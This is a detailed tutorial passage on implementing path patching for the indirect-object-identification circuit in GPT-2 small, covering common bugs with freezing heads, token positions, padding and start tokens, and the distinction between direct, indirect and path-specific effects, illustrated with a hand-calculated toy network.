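Researchers still use the technique on larger models. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied prompts that put objects in boxes, swap the contents of two boxes and ask what one of them contains. They traced the answer back through five groups of heads in Gemma and Llama models, with separate experiments for queries and values. At each stage they kept a fixed number of top-ranked senders, between 10 and 50, a rule that selects some heads even if none of them matter. After they removed heads that contributed less than 1%, the circuit they report for Gemma had 38 of the model's 672 heads and none from the last group.

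Students who compare their results with a published list should use the one in the original paper, because errors in other lists could make them spend hours looking for a bug in correct code. Mechanistic Validity's *Implementational Mode*, a web guide, gives the S-Inhibition Heads as 7.3, 7.10, 8.6, 8.10 and 8.11, which omits 7.9 and includes two heads that aren't in the circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 attributes the circuit to Anthropic and names 5.8 and 6.9 as the standard induction heads. Head 5.8 is in the circuit, but the trace through the values finds 5.5. Even Merullo and colleagues give one of their inhibition heads as 13.14 in some places and 13.13 in others.

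### Errors in choosing or saving the receiver

Several mistakes are specific to this exercise. Hand calculation on the toy network, with b as the intended receiver, gives:

| Procedure | Final Y | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | −6 |
| Freeze b's input as well as its output | 9 | 0 |
| Save b's output in pass C, after freezing it | 9 | 0 |
| Insert b's output from the counterfactual run | 3 | −6 |
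| Skip pass D and read Y from pass C | 6 | −3 |

Freezing the queries along with the outputs makes every score zero, because the saved query is then the original query and pass D repeats pass B. A student can make this mistake by looping over all the stored activations and writing them back. According to TransformerLens, hooks run in the order the user registers them. If the student registers the saving hook before the freezing hook at the same point, it saves the new query and the code happens to work, but swapping the two lines breaks it.

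Another error is to patch the receiver's output instead of its query. If the student saves that output in pass C after the freezing hook has run, every score is zero, which is at least suspicious. If the output comes from the counterfactual run, it is the same whichever sender the student is testing, so all 144 senders get the same score for their effect through 9.6. This can be harder to notice than a grid of zeros.

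This last error doesn't show up in the toy network because b depends only on a. It does show up if we add a second head c, so that b = 2(a + m) + c and Y = a + m + c + b. Suppose c is 1 in the original run and 0 in the counterfactual run. The correct scores through b are then −6 for a and −1 for c, but the faulty procedure gives −7 for both.

A student who skips pass D gets a more convincing but wrong result. The logits of pass C reflect only the sender's direct effect on the output, so the grid is the one from the first exercise, with the same five heads standing out. The student may conclude that the Name Movers control their own queries. But three of these heads are in layers 10 and 11, where every score should be zero. A student who skipped those layers to save time would see only 9.6 and 9.9, and could explain them as senders to 10.0.

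The hardest error to notice is probably patching queries, keys and values together and calling the result a query effect. This is easy to do by accident because GPT-2 computes all three in one matrix multiplication. The hook `blocks.{i}.attn.qkv.hook_out` contains the combined result, which is three times as wide as the residual stream. Saving a head's recomputed output before freezing it also mixes the three effects, because queries, keys and values all contribute to that output.

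In the Name Mover exercise, this error may hardly change the scores. A replacement at END leaves the keys and values at all earlier positions unchanged. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) uses this to save computation in GPT-2 small, recomputing only the last position and reusing the stored keys and values for the rest. So the only extra changes are to the key and value at END, which matter little if the Name Movers attend mostly to the names. The student then gets roughly the right answer and keeps the faulty code.

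The same code then fails one step further back, where the receivers are the S-Inhibition Heads and the senders act at S2. There, the senders can change both the keys and the values. Wang and colleagues found that patching Duplicate Token Heads 0.1 and 3.0 lowers the logit difference through the values but raises it through the keys. When a student patches both together, the two effects partly cancel, and the heads look less important than they are. The Northeastern page rightly tells students to patch the three inputs separately, but it then tells them to treat the input with the largest effect as the type of connection. For these two heads, that rule would hide a second connection with the opposite sign.

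## Patching at the wrong token position

The trace runs backward through the sentence as well as through the layers. It starts at the last token, moves to the second "John", and ends at the word after the first "John". At each step the student must specify which position to patch, and a wrong choice rarely raises an error.

### Which position each step concerns

Wang and colleagues describe each head by the position it writes to, which is also the position its query comes from. When they describe the S-Inhibition Heads as "active at END", they mean that these heads write their output at END. The values these heads copy come mostly from S2.

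| Receiver | Position of sender and receiver | Where the receiving heads write |
|---|---|---|
| Final residual stream | END | (the logits follow directly) |
| Queries of the Name Movers | END | END |
| Values of the S-Inhibition Heads | S2 | END |
| Keys of the Induction Heads | S1+1 | S2 |

The sender and the receiver share a position in every row. Between rows, the receiving head moves information from one position to another. The Previous Token Heads first move it from S1 to S1+1, then the Induction Heads move it from S1+1 to S2, and the S-Inhibition Heads move it from S2 to END.

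A student who takes "active at END" too literally will save the S-Inhibition Heads' values at END. Patching heads 0.1 and 3.0 at S2 then has exactly zero effect, so the trace seems to stop at the S-Inhibition Heads.

### Why frozen heads keep positions apart

In the first exercise, a change at another position couldn't reach END, because only attention moves information between positions and pass C freezes the output of every head. The same is true for any other receiver.

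Suppose pass C replaces the sender's output at S2. The stream at S2 changes, and so do the outputs of the later MLPs there. The stream at every other position stays as it was in pass B, and so does any query, key or value computed from it.

Let P be the positions where pass C patches the sender, and Q the positions where pass D inserts the receiver's saved values. Only positions in both P and Q can contribute to the score, because the saved values match the original ones outside P, and pass D doesn't use them outside Q. When the receiver is the final residual stream, Q contains only END, because the logit difference depends on no other position.

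Patching the sender everywhere therefore gives the same answer as patching it only at the receiver's position, if pass D inserts the receiver only there. The student can also patch the sender at one position and insert the receiver everywhere. This is exact when all the receivers are in one layer. With receivers in several layers, the extra insertions stop a later receiver from responding to an earlier one at those positions, which could shift the score a little.

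The toy network needs a second position to show this. Let the sender write 2 at S2 and 1 at END in the original run, and 0 at both in the counterfactual run. The MLP again outputs half of what the sender writes at each position. The later head b writes at END, but it reads from S2:

b = 2(a_S2 + m_S2)

Y = a_END + m_END + b

In the original run, b is 6 and Y is 7.5. Hand calculation gives these scores:

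| Where the sender is patched | Path patching to the output | Path patching to b's input at S2 | Node patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| END | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| S2 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Both | −1.5 | −6 | −7.5 |

In the two path-patching columns, the last row matches the row for the correct position, and the wrong position gives zero. (A student can turn that zero into a test of the freezing.)

Node patching lacks the protection that freezing gives path patching, because it recomputes the later heads, which carry changes from one position to another. The example hook in the older arena-in-12-weeks guide replaces a head's output at every position. That is a legitimate experiment, but its score combines the head's effects at all positions. A student who copies the hook into path patching avoids an error only because the later heads are frozen.

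The rule also shows what goes wrong when a student patches the sender and inserts the receiver's input at too many positions. If b instead splits its attention equally between S2 and END, then b = (a_S2 + m_S2) + (a_END + m_END). Calculated by hand, the sender's effect through b's input at S2 is −3, but patching the sender and inserting b's input at both positions gives −4.5. In GPT-2, the S-Inhibition Heads give S2 only about half of their attention, so a student who patches and inserts at every position will also measure effects through values at other tokens.

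### A start token in one place and not in another

By default, TransformerLens puts a start token in front of any string it tokenises, even for models trained without one, because attention heads tend to attend to the first position when no other token is relevant. The setting applies only to text input, according to the documentation page *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, so a prompt passed as a tensor of token numbers gets no start token. Off-by-one position errors usually come from this setting, according to notes in the library's newer source code.

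Students can easily mix the two conventions in one notebook. *attribution_path_patch.py* builds its dataset without a start token, although the library adds one by default. This works if the student runs the model on the dataset's token IDs. If the student passes the sentences as strings instead, the library adds a start token and every other token moves one place to the right, but the stored positions don't change.

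| Position | Token | Index without start token | Index with start token | Token now found at the old index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IO | Mary | 1 | 2 | When |
| S1 | John | 3 | 4 | and |
| S1+1 | went | 4 | 5 | John |
| S2 | John | 9 | 10 | , |
| END | to | 13 | 14 | drink |

The effect of this error depends on the step. If the student patches the sender at "drink" but reads the logits at the real last token, all 144 scores are zero, which is easy to notice. The error is harder to notice when patching the path to the Induction Heads' keys. If the code patches heads 2.2 and 4.11 at the first "John", it replaces outputs that mostly copy information from "and". That word is the same in both prompts, so the replacement changes little and the scores will probably be close to zero. The student may wrongly conclude that the Induction Heads don't rely on Previous Token Heads.

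A student can also make the opposite mistake, looking up positions in a string, which includes the start token, and then running the model on tokens without one. With a 14-token prompt, PyTorch raises an error at END because index 14 doesn't exist. A student working on S2 gets no error and patches "gave", the token at index 10.

The shift is harmless if the student counts from the end of the prompt, since the extra token is at the front. It is also harmless if both runs have the start token and the student finds every position in the exact tokens given to the model. Scores with and without a start token may still differ slightly, because the start token changes which token the heads attend to by default.

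The same default can spoil the logit difference. Calling `to_tokens(" Mary")` returns the start token followed by the name's token. A student who takes the first entry as the name's token ID gets the start token for both names, so the logit difference is zero on every prompt. The newer guide from arena-in-12-weeks turns the start token off here.

### Padding and index −1

Prompts of different lengths don't fit into one tensor, so the tokenizer pads the shorter ones. Index −1 is END for every prompt if the padding is on the left, but only for the longest prompts if it is on the right.

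A comment in the code of the newer arena-in-12-weeks guide says that TransformerLens pads on the left. This is wrong for the function the guide calls. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), a listing of the source code from May 2026, shows that the library uses the padding side the user specifies. If the user specifies none, it uses the tokenizer's own setting, and if there is no such setting, it pads on the right. The tokenizer comes from Hugging Face's transformers library, which also pads on the right by default, according to a note on a code change titled *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline*. The guide's results are correct because its eight prompts all have the same length, but a reader who reuses the code with prompts of different lengths may get wrong results.

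In TransformerLens version 3, TransformerBridge pads a list of several strings on the left before running the model, but `to_tokens()` pads on the side set in the tokenizer, normally the right. A student who looks up token positions with `to_tokens()` and then passes the strings to the model can therefore patch at the wrong positions.

Two templates from Wang and colleagues show how far padding can shift a token's position. "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" has 15 tokens, and the version with "were thinking about going" and "wanted to give" has 20. With a start token and padding on the right, S2 in the short prompt is at index 11. With padding on the left, S2 is at index 16, and index 11 is "went". The long prompt has no padding, so its positions are correct either way, and a student who checks only that prompt will miss the error.

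Now suppose the student patches the sender at index −1 in right-padded prompts but reads the logits at the true END. In the shorter prompts, the patched position comes after END. Later positions can't affect earlier ones, so the patch has exactly zero effect in those prompts. If half the prompts are shorter and the true effect is −3 in every prompt, the measured average is −1.5. The measured effects of all heads shrink by roughly the same factor, so the right heads still stand out and the error is easy to miss. It matters when the student compares effect sizes with published percentages or applies a threshold.

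If the student also reads the logits at index −1, the shorter prompts give the model's prediction for what follows a row of end-of-text tokens. This should move the baseline well away from the published 3.56, so the student can catch the error before patching anything.

Left-padded prompts need adjusted position numbers and an attention mask, which tells the model to ignore the padding. The older HookedTransformer class computes both whenever the tokenizer is set to pad on the left. TransformerBridge computes them only for lists of strings, so if the input is a tensor of tokens, the real tokens attend to the padding and get the wrong position embeddings. In the version 3 source, `to_tokens()` accepts a `padding_side` argument but never passes it to the tokenizer, so the argument has no effect.

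Padding on the right is safer for code that passes tensors to the model, as the reference implementation does. The padding comes after the real tokens, so it can't affect them, and the student only has to store END separately for each prompt. Finding END by counting the tokens that aren't padding causes an error, because GPT-2 uses the same end-of-text marker for padding and as its start token. The count leaves out the start token, so subtracting one gives the index of "drink" instead of END. Using prompts of equal length avoids these problems.

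### Prompts that do not line up

Path patching copies an activation from one prompt into another, so the two positions have to correspond. Wang and colleagues chose single-token words, so positions always correspond within a template. If a student replaces "Mary" with a name that GPT-2 splits into two tokens, everything after it in the counterfactual prompt moves one place to the right. Index 4 is then the second name instead of "went", index 9 is the comma instead of S2, and index 13 is "drink" instead of END.

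The code often crashes because the tensors have different lengths. But it still runs if padding has made the lengths equal, if a later word is one token shorter, or if the student copies only one position at a time. A start token in only one of the two runs has the same effect.

The sweep to the output may look nearly right despite the mismatch. A Name Mover's output at "drink" in the counterfactual prompt contains nothing about "Mary", so inserting it at END still removes the head's contribution and lowers the score. Results for heads earlier in the circuit are unreliable. For heads 0.1 and 3.0, the patch inserts an output computed at a comma, which differs from the original token in word and grammatical role as well as in whether a name has occurred before. A change in the score could come from any of these differences.

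Pairing prompts from different templates causes the same problem, even when the names are ordinary. A given position plays different grammatical roles in different templates, which is why Wang and colleagues computed the averages for their knockouts within each template. A student who generates the two sets of prompts separately, or shuffles one of them, loses the match between templates. *attribution_path_patch.py* avoids the problem by making each counterfactual prompt from the original sentence.

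Spaces can also shift token positions, and two strings may tokenize differently when joined than they do separately. Printing both prompts' token lists one under the other shows any misalignment in a few seconds.

Token positions don't need to have the same indexes in both prompts if the student looks them up separately for each prompt. Wang and colleagues patched the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs from prompts with a longer opening but the same distance between S1 and S2, and the logit difference went from 3.56 to 3.57. For these heads, at least, the student can patch the output at END in one prompt into END in the other, even if the two indexes differ. A head whose output depends on absolute position might behave differently.

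### A list of positions

Even prompts of equal length can have their key tokens in different places, because the templates are used with the names in both orders. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", S1+1 is "went", at index 4. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", it is "and", at index 2. S2 and END are at 9 and 13 in both. A student who hardcodes these positions will get correct results when patching paths to the output, the Name Movers' queries and the S-Inhibition Heads' values. But the next step, patching paths to the Induction Heads' keys, will use the wrong token in half of the prompts.

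The remedy is a list with one position per prompt, but PyTorch offers two ways of using it that look alike:

```python
# pos: [N], one position for each prompt

z[:, pos, head]                  # [N, N, d_head]
z[torch.arange(N), pos, head]    # [N, d_head]
```

The first line selects every listed position in every prompt. With the two prompts above and `pos` equal to [4, 2], it selects four vectors, those at "went" and "and" in both sentences. The second line pairs each prompt with its own position, so it selects only two. An assignment such as `new_z[:, pos, head] = cf_z[:, pos, head]` raises no error because both sides have the same shape.

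By the rule about P and Q, this mistake is harmless if the student makes it only with the sender, because the receiver takes nothing from the extra patched positions. It is also harmless if every entry in the list is the same, as with END in prompts of equal length. It matters when both the sender and the receiver use the first form. The score for head 4.11 then includes its effect through "and" in sentences where "and" follows "Mary", although that effect has nothing to do with the repeated name. With 200 prompts from 15 templates, the list covers a large part of each sentence, so the result is close to that of patching and inserting everywhere.

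Students can make the same mistake when selecting the logits of the names. arena-in-12-weeks warns that a plain index would select "Mary" for every prompt, and uses PyTorch's `gather` function to look up each prompt's own pair of names. Its eight prompts contain each pair of names in both orders, so the correct and incorrect names are the same set. Plain indexing therefore gives a logit difference of exactly zero when averaged over every prompt and every name.

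### One position off in an induction score

A documented off-by-one position error comes from a related exercise, which used a score to find induction heads in GPT-2 small and involved no path patching. The usual test gives the model N random tokens followed by the same N tokens. At index q in the second half, the earlier copy of the current token is at q − N. An induction head attends to the token after that copy, at q − N + 1. Wang and colleagues repeated 100 tokens, so their induction score measures attention to the token 99 places back.

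One programmer, working in about 300 lines of Python, wrote this instead:

```python
key_positions = query_positions - N
```

The line leaves out the + 1, so the score measured attention to the earlier copy of the token instead of the token after it. In the circuit for the name task, this mistake picks out Duplicate Token Heads, which attend from S2 to S1, instead of Induction Heads, which attend from S2 to S1+1.

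The programmer had already published the first version and stated that it recovered all five induction heads on a published list. The tests passed because they contained the same wrong formula. About two hours later, the programmer was working through an example for the documentation and couldn't explain why the target should be at that index. The original definition confirmed that the formula was wrong. With the corrected formula, the five published heads scored highest, all above 0.81, and the next head scored 0.55. The programmer then added a test in which all the attention goes to the earlier copy and the score must be zero.

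## Freezing the wrong components: direct and mediated effects

A student who patches the right head at the right position will still measure the wrong effect if they forget to freeze the other heads in pass C, or freeze more than they intended. The code still runs and returns a plausible result in both cases.

### Where the distinction comes from

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) illustrates the problem with a contraceptive pill that may cause thrombosis. Pregnancy also makes thrombosis more likely, so the pill indirectly lowers the risk by preventing pregnancy. Its total effect combines the harmful direct effect with this protective indirect one, so a doctor can't tell from the total alone how dangerous the pill is.

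Let X be the cause, Y the outcome and Z whatever lies between them. The cause changes from a reference value x* to a new value x. Write Z(x) for the value Z takes when X is x, and Y(x, z) for the outcome when X is x and Z is z. Then

total effect = Y(x, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

natural direct effect = Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

natural indirect effect = Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

The direct effect is how much the outcome changes when the cause changes but the intermediate variables keep their old values. The indirect effect is how much the outcome changes when the cause stays the same but the intermediate variables take the values they would have had if it had changed. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces this definition of the direct effect to a 1992 paper by Robins and Greenland, who called the effect "pure", while Pearl calls it "natural".

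Path patching to the output computes a natural direct effect, where x* is the sender's output in the original run, x is its output in the counterfactual run, and Z is the set of outputs of all the later heads. Freezing those heads in pass C supplies Z(x*). Natural direct effects are hard to measure in medicine because, as Pearl explains, the experimenter would have to observe the same patients both with and without the treatment. A student can easily measure them in GPT-2 by running the model on the same prompt as often as necessary and combining activations from different runs.

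Pearl also defines a controlled direct effect, which holds Z at a chosen value z on both sides of the comparison. If a treatment works only together with aspirin, and a patient takes aspirin only when treated, the natural direct effect is zero because the untreated patient takes no aspirin. But if the experimenter fixes the aspirin at a positive dose, the controlled direct effect is not zero. Similarly, a student who froze the later heads at their average outputs in both runs would get a controlled effect, which could differ from the natural one.

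The definitions don't specify which variables belong in Z. Wang and colleagues include only attention heads, so they count paths through the MLPs as direct. Adding the MLPs to Z gives a different direct effect, which is equally legitimate but needs a different description.

### Three scores for the same sender

The toy network shows how much these choices matter. The sender a is again 2 in the original run and 0 in the counterfactual run, and the receiver is the output Y, which is 9 in the original run. Hand calculation gives:

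| Procedure | a | m | b | Y | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node patching: freeze nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −9 |
| Path patching: freeze b, recompute m | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | −3 |
| Edge patching: freeze b and m | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 | −2 |

All three scores are correct. The −9 is the sender's total effect, the −3 is its effect along paths that pass through no other head, and the −2 is the effect of its own term in the final sum.

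A student can also freeze the MLP and leave the later head free, perhaps by attaching the freezing hooks to the wrong components. Then m stays at 1, b becomes 2(0 + 1) = 2, and Y is 3, so the score is −6. This happens to equal the sender's effect through b from the previous exercise, so a student who finds −6 needs to check every component's value to tell which experiment the code ran.

### Why the parts may not add up

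In the toy network, the direct effect of −3 and the effect of −6 through b add up to the total of −9. This sum isn't a reliable test on GPT-2. Pearl notes that subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives the indirect effect in linear systems. In a nonlinear system such as GPT-2, the result of that subtraction may not equal the indirect effect.

The aspirin example shows that the natural direct and indirect effects may not add up to the total effect. Suppose the treatment and aspirin each do nothing alone, but the treated patient takes aspirin and recovers. The total effect is a recovery, but both natural effects are zero because the recovery requires the combination.

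The toy network behaves similarly if a final MLP caps the output at 5. By hand calculation, the original output is then 5 instead of 9. Patching only the direct routes lowers the uncapped output to 6, which the MLP cuts to 5, so the direct effect is 0. Patching only the input to b lowers the output to 3, a change of −2, and patching the node lowers it to 0, a change of −5. The direct effect and the effect through b add up to −2, which leaves −3 of the node's total effect unexplained.

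The sum fails when a later nonlinear component takes both the sender's output and head b's output as input. A nonlinear head b would not have been enough, because its output would still only be added to the sender's. In GPT-2, the MLPs and the final LayerNorm combine the two nonlinearly at every position. Attention adds another interaction, because a head multiplies queries by keys and uses the resulting weights to average the values.

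Another, simpler reason a student's numbers won't add up is that a sweep into the Name Movers' queries covers only one kind of input to three heads, whereas the effect of −6 passes through the whole input of the only later head. Covering every route would require including the queries, keys and values of every later head at every position, and even then the interactions would remain.

Subtracting the direct effect from the node-patching score gives a well-defined remainder, which measures what the later heads add when they respond to a sender that has already changed. In the capped network, that remainder is −5, while path patching through b gives −2. A student who reports the remainder as the effect "through the later heads" should say that they got it by subtraction.

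### Leaving out the freeze

The most serious error in this family is to patch the sender in pass C and let all the later heads recompute. In the reference code for the first exercise, it takes a change to one line:

```python
# correct: a hook on every layer holds the other heads fixed
hooks = [(z_name(i), make_hook(i)) for i in range(12)]

# missing freeze: a hook on the sender's layer only
hooks = [(z_name(layer), make_hook(layer))]
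```

The shorter version turns path patching into node patching, which changes the toy score from −3 to −9. It looks reasonable because the sender is the only head the student wants to change. The scores for GPT-2's 12 heads in layer 11 stay the same, because no head comes after them. The earlier the sender's layer, the more heads can respond to it.

The S-Inhibition Heads give the clearest published example of what this does to a result. They have no large direct effect on the logits, but when Wang and colleagues node patched all four together, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to between 2.45 and −3.16, a drop of 31% to 189% depending on the altered prompt. A student's grid will show different numbers, because it scores each head separately and path patching uses three-name prompts, which were not among the altered prompts here, but heads that write little of the answer themselves will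 still look decisive.

Knocking out the Name Movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, even though they write the answer. A knockout and a patch are different interventions, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, a student who ranked heads by total effect could easily put the S-Inhibition Heads above the Name Movers and wrongly conclude that the S-Inhibition Heads copy the name to the output.

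Node patching was the right method for the S-Inhibition experiment, which measured effects on the final answer. Wang and colleagues chose to recompute everything because later Name Movers and Negative Name Movers respond to earlier heads in the same classes, and freezing the later heads would have removed those responses. Students go wrong only when they describe such a score as a direct effect.

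When the receiver is another head, a missing freeze affects the saved query, key or value. The toy network can't show this because it has no head between a and b. Adding a head c that copies the sender gives c = a, b = 2(a + m) + c and Y = a + m + c + b. Calculated by hand, the original output is 13. With c frozen in pass C, the sender's effect through b's input is −6. Without the freeze, c falls to 0, which lowers the saved input further and makes the effect −8. The extra −2 is the effect of the path from a through c to b.

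In GPT-2, this error can add arrows that skip a stage of the circuit. Suppose the student patches head 3.0 at S2 and saves the Name Movers' queries at END. The correct score is zero because, with the other heads frozen, nothing can carry the change from S2 to END. If the S-Inhibition Heads recompute, they read the change at S2 and move it to END, so head 3.0 seems to write directly into the Name Movers' queries. The reference code patches the sender only at END, which prevents this result but not errors from routes through other heads at END.

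The freeze can also be incomplete. Python's `range(layer, 11)` stops at layer 10, so a student who uses it in the first exercise leaves all 12 heads of layer 11 unfrozen, including the Negative Name Mover 11.10. Most scores may change only a little, which makes the bug harder to find than a complete omission. The freeze is also incomplete if a student freezes only the layers before the first receiver. With 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 as receivers, the unfrozen heads of layer 9 can then change the query of 10.0.

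Freezing too much in pass D causes the opposite problem. After the student inserts the receiver's new value, the rest of the model has to run normally. When the receivers are the S-Inhibition Heads' values, their effect reaches the logits mainly through the Name Movers. If the student recomputes only the receiving heads in pass D and freezes all the others, the Name Movers' outputs can't change, and the scores for heads 0.1, 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9 will be close to zero. This error doesn't show up in the toy network, because b writes straight to the output.

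### Acting through a head or being amplified by it

Node patching also can't distinguish between a head that needs another head to affect the output and one whose effect another head merely amplifies. Take two networks with the same sender a, which again falls from 2 to 0:

- In one network, b = 3a and Y = b. The output depends on the sender only through b.
- In the other, b = 2a and Y = a + b. The sender reaches the output itself, and b amplifies its effect.

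By hand calculation, the output falls from 6 to 0 in both networks, so node patching gives −6 for both. With b frozen, the direct effect is 0 in the network where b is the only route, but −2 in the network where b amplifies.

Whether an effect is direct or mediated determines what the student should look for next. If the direct effect is zero, the sender's output may be a signal that another head uses, as is mostly the case for the S-Inhibition Heads, and it makes little sense to look for the answer in that output. If the direct effect is substantial, the sender's output already favours one of the names, and later heads adjust the result.

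An adjustment can also offset part of the sender's direct effect. With b = −0.5a and Y = a + b, the total effect is −1 and the direct effect is −2. So a missing freeze can shrink a score instead of inflating it. For a Name Mover, it lets the negative and backup heads respond, which will probably make the score smaller. Because the error can go in either direction, a student can't correct for it afterwards by scaling every score down.

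To find out whether a later head amplifies or opposes the sender, the student has to rerun the experiment with that head as the receiver, because a direct effect alone doesn't show this.

### Descriptions that omit the freeze

Students can make this mistake by following written instructions faithfully. Northeastern University's course page has a general list of steps as well as the implementation steps described earlier. The general list correctly describes edge patching as replacing only "A's contribution to B's input". But the implementation steps end with "Continue forward pass normally" and don't mention holding other heads fixed or restoring the stream after B has read it.

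The toy network gives several answers, depending on how a student reads these lists. The page inserts clean values into the corrupted run, so a starts at 0, the replacement is 2, and the scores are positive. With a as A and b as B, hand calculation gives:

| Reading of the instructions | Score |
|---|---|
| Change only the sender's term in b's input | 4 |
| Change b's input and let the MLP respond, as Wang and colleagues do | 6 |
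| Change the sender's term in the stream just before b, and leave it changed | 6 |
| Change the sender's output where it writes it, and recompute everything | 9 |

Both scores of 6 include the route a → b → Y, but one also includes a → m → b → Y, while the other includes the sender's own route to the output, which bypasses b. The page's conclusion that a high score means "A causally influences B" follows only if the change can't reach the output without going through B.

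In a later exercise on the same page, called a path patching test, students copy the activations of five heads from a pun into a sentence without one. This is node patching of five heads at once. It is a good way to check whether those heads together can transfer the model's recognition of the pun, which is the purpose of the exercise, but it gives no information about the connections among them.

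*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) uses the term "path patching" in a similar way. The paper looks for the heads that make GPT-2 small choose "walks" after "Alice" and "walk" after "Alice and Bob". Its method section defines path patching as replacing a component's activation with one from a counterfactual input, without specifying a receiver or any frozen heads. The results section says the same grid of scores came from activation patching, and the limitations mention "cascading effects" that could exaggerate the importance of some heads. The code may do more than the text reports, but these details all point to node patching.

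The damage to the paper's conclusions is probably modest. The strongest head, 11.7, and the heads ranked second and fourth are all in layer 11. No heads come after that layer, so freezing would not have changed their scores. Africa used the ranking to choose heads for a greedy search, and total effects are a reasonable starting point for that. Africa then judged the resulting circuit by knocking out everything else. The 12-head circuit for the simplest sentences reached an accuracy of 0.65, against 0.70 for the full model. The paper also assigns roles to heads by their attention patterns and makes no claims about which head feeds which.

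The label is misleading in the grid's caption, which describes heads with scores near zero as having minimal "direct impact". A node-patching score near zero shows only that the total effect is small. The direct effect could be large if later heads cancel it. Scores for the circuit's early heads, some of which are in layers 0 and 1, also include the effects of all the later heads' responses to the patch.

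Calling head replacement path patching has some precedent. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to arbitrary sets of paths. In one of their GPT-2 experiments, they gave the counterfactual input to all paths through a single head, and repeated this for each of the 144 heads. This is the same as replacing the head's output and recomputing everything after it. So replacing a head can count as path patching if the chosen set contains every path through it, but the result is then a total effect.

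Recent papers don't agree on the terms either. *HydraHead* (2026) describes activation patching as measuring each component's "direct effect on the output", with all other components at their clean values. Implementing that description literally would give −2 in the toy network, while ordinary activation patching gives −9. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes path patching as freezing the attention weights. A head with frozen weights still attends to the same places, but its output can change if the values change. In the name task, freezing the weights would stop the S-Inhibition Heads from changing where the Name Movers attend, which is their main effect. It would also allow effects to pass through values along routes that Wang and colleagues block.

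### MLPs are a choice to declare

A student who wants to reproduce the published circuit has one correct way to treat the attention heads, but how to treat the MLPs depends more on the question being asked. *How To Do Patching Fast* distinguishes two procedures that are easy to confuse. Edge patching changes what one component sends directly to another, and it treats each MLP as a separate component. The method of Wang and colleagues changes all paths between two heads that pass through no components other than MLPs. The two procedures are the same only if no MLP lies between the sender and the receiver.

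The choice also affects scores for paths from one head to another. In the toy network, path patching gives −6 for the sender's effect through b, because the MLP also passes the change to b. Edge patching from a to b leaves the MLP's output at 1, so b's input is 1 instead of 0. By hand calculation, b is then 2, Y is 5 and the score is −4.

Freezing the MLP can hide a connection entirely. Suppose b reads only the MLP, so that b = 2m. The direct edge from a to b then has a score of zero, even though a affects b through the MLP. Path patching with the MLP recomputed gives −2. In GPT-2, an MLP could turn one head's output into a form that a later head can use, and a student who froze the MLPs would miss the link between the two heads.

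Wang and colleagues recomputed the MLPs because they wanted to explain the attention heads. They had some reason to think the heads were enough to explain the name task, because the model still performed well when they knocked out any single MLP other than the first. But when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first, the model could no longer do the task. So the MLPs do contribute, and recomputing them attributes part of their effect to the heads. This complicates the results more for early heads, which have more MLPs after them.

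Edge patching is better if the student wants the MLPs to appear in the circuit diagram. It is also the basis of automated searches such as ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which tests connections one at a time and removes those with little effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, defines path patching as replacing the activation along a single edge. A student who implements this definition should therefore expect results that differ from those of Wang and colleagues, even if the code is correct.

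Edges are also easier to patch, because when everything between the sender and the receiver is frozen, the receiver's input changes by exactly the change in the sender's output. *How To Do Patching Fast* uses this to patch many edges in one forward pass by adding the stored differences at each receiver. For the edge to GPT-2's final residual stream, a student can skip pass C and add the difference to the original stream. This shortcut fails when MLPs count as part of the direct route, because their outputs have to be recomputed.

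Patching all the edges that leave a component is the same as patching the node. In the toy network, the separate edge scores also add up to the node's score of −9. The edge from a to Y gives −2 and the edge from a to b gives −4. The edge from a to m gives −3, because the MLP's output falls by 1 and b's output then falls by 2. This −3 happens to equal the direct effect in path patching, although the two include different routes.

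Students can state in one sentence which components they froze and which they recomputed, for example "We froze all other heads at their original outputs and recomputed the MLPs". Students who accidentally freeze the MLPs, perhaps by writing back every stored activation, will probably still see the Name Movers in the first exercise. The mistake is likely to have a larger effect for earlier senders.

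### Giving each path its own input

All these procedures select some of the routes between the sender and the output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues make the selection explicit with an operation they call Treeify. Whenever two components use the same earlier result, Treeify copies everything that produced it, until each path through the network has its own copy of the input. The experimenter can then replace some of these copies with the counterfactual input and leave the rest unchanged.

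For the toy network, this means writing out the formula for Y and numbering each occurrence of a:

Y = a₁ + 0.5a₂ + 2a₃ + 2(0.5a₄)

When all four copies are 2, Y is still 9. Setting one copy to 0 patches exactly one route. The contributions below are calculated by hand, and the other columns show which routes each procedure includes.

| Route | Contribution | Node patching | Path patching to Y | Edge patching to Y | Path patching through b |
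|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a → Y | −2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| a → m → Y | −1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| a → b → Y | −4 | yes | no | no | yes |
| a → m → b → Y | −2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Total | −9 | −9 | −3 | −2 | −6 |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that the output of such an experiment is a deterministic version of what Pearl calls a path-specific effect. They use the method mainly to test a complete hypothesis. The researcher lists the paths that should matter, gives the counterfactual input to all the others, and checks how much the output changes. In a two-layer transformer without MLPs, their first hypothesis about the paths into two induction heads explained 28.2% of those heads' effect on the model's loss. After they added several groups of paths, it explained 73.5%. This test shows how much of the behaviour a proposed set of paths leaves out, which a sweep over single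 heads can't do.

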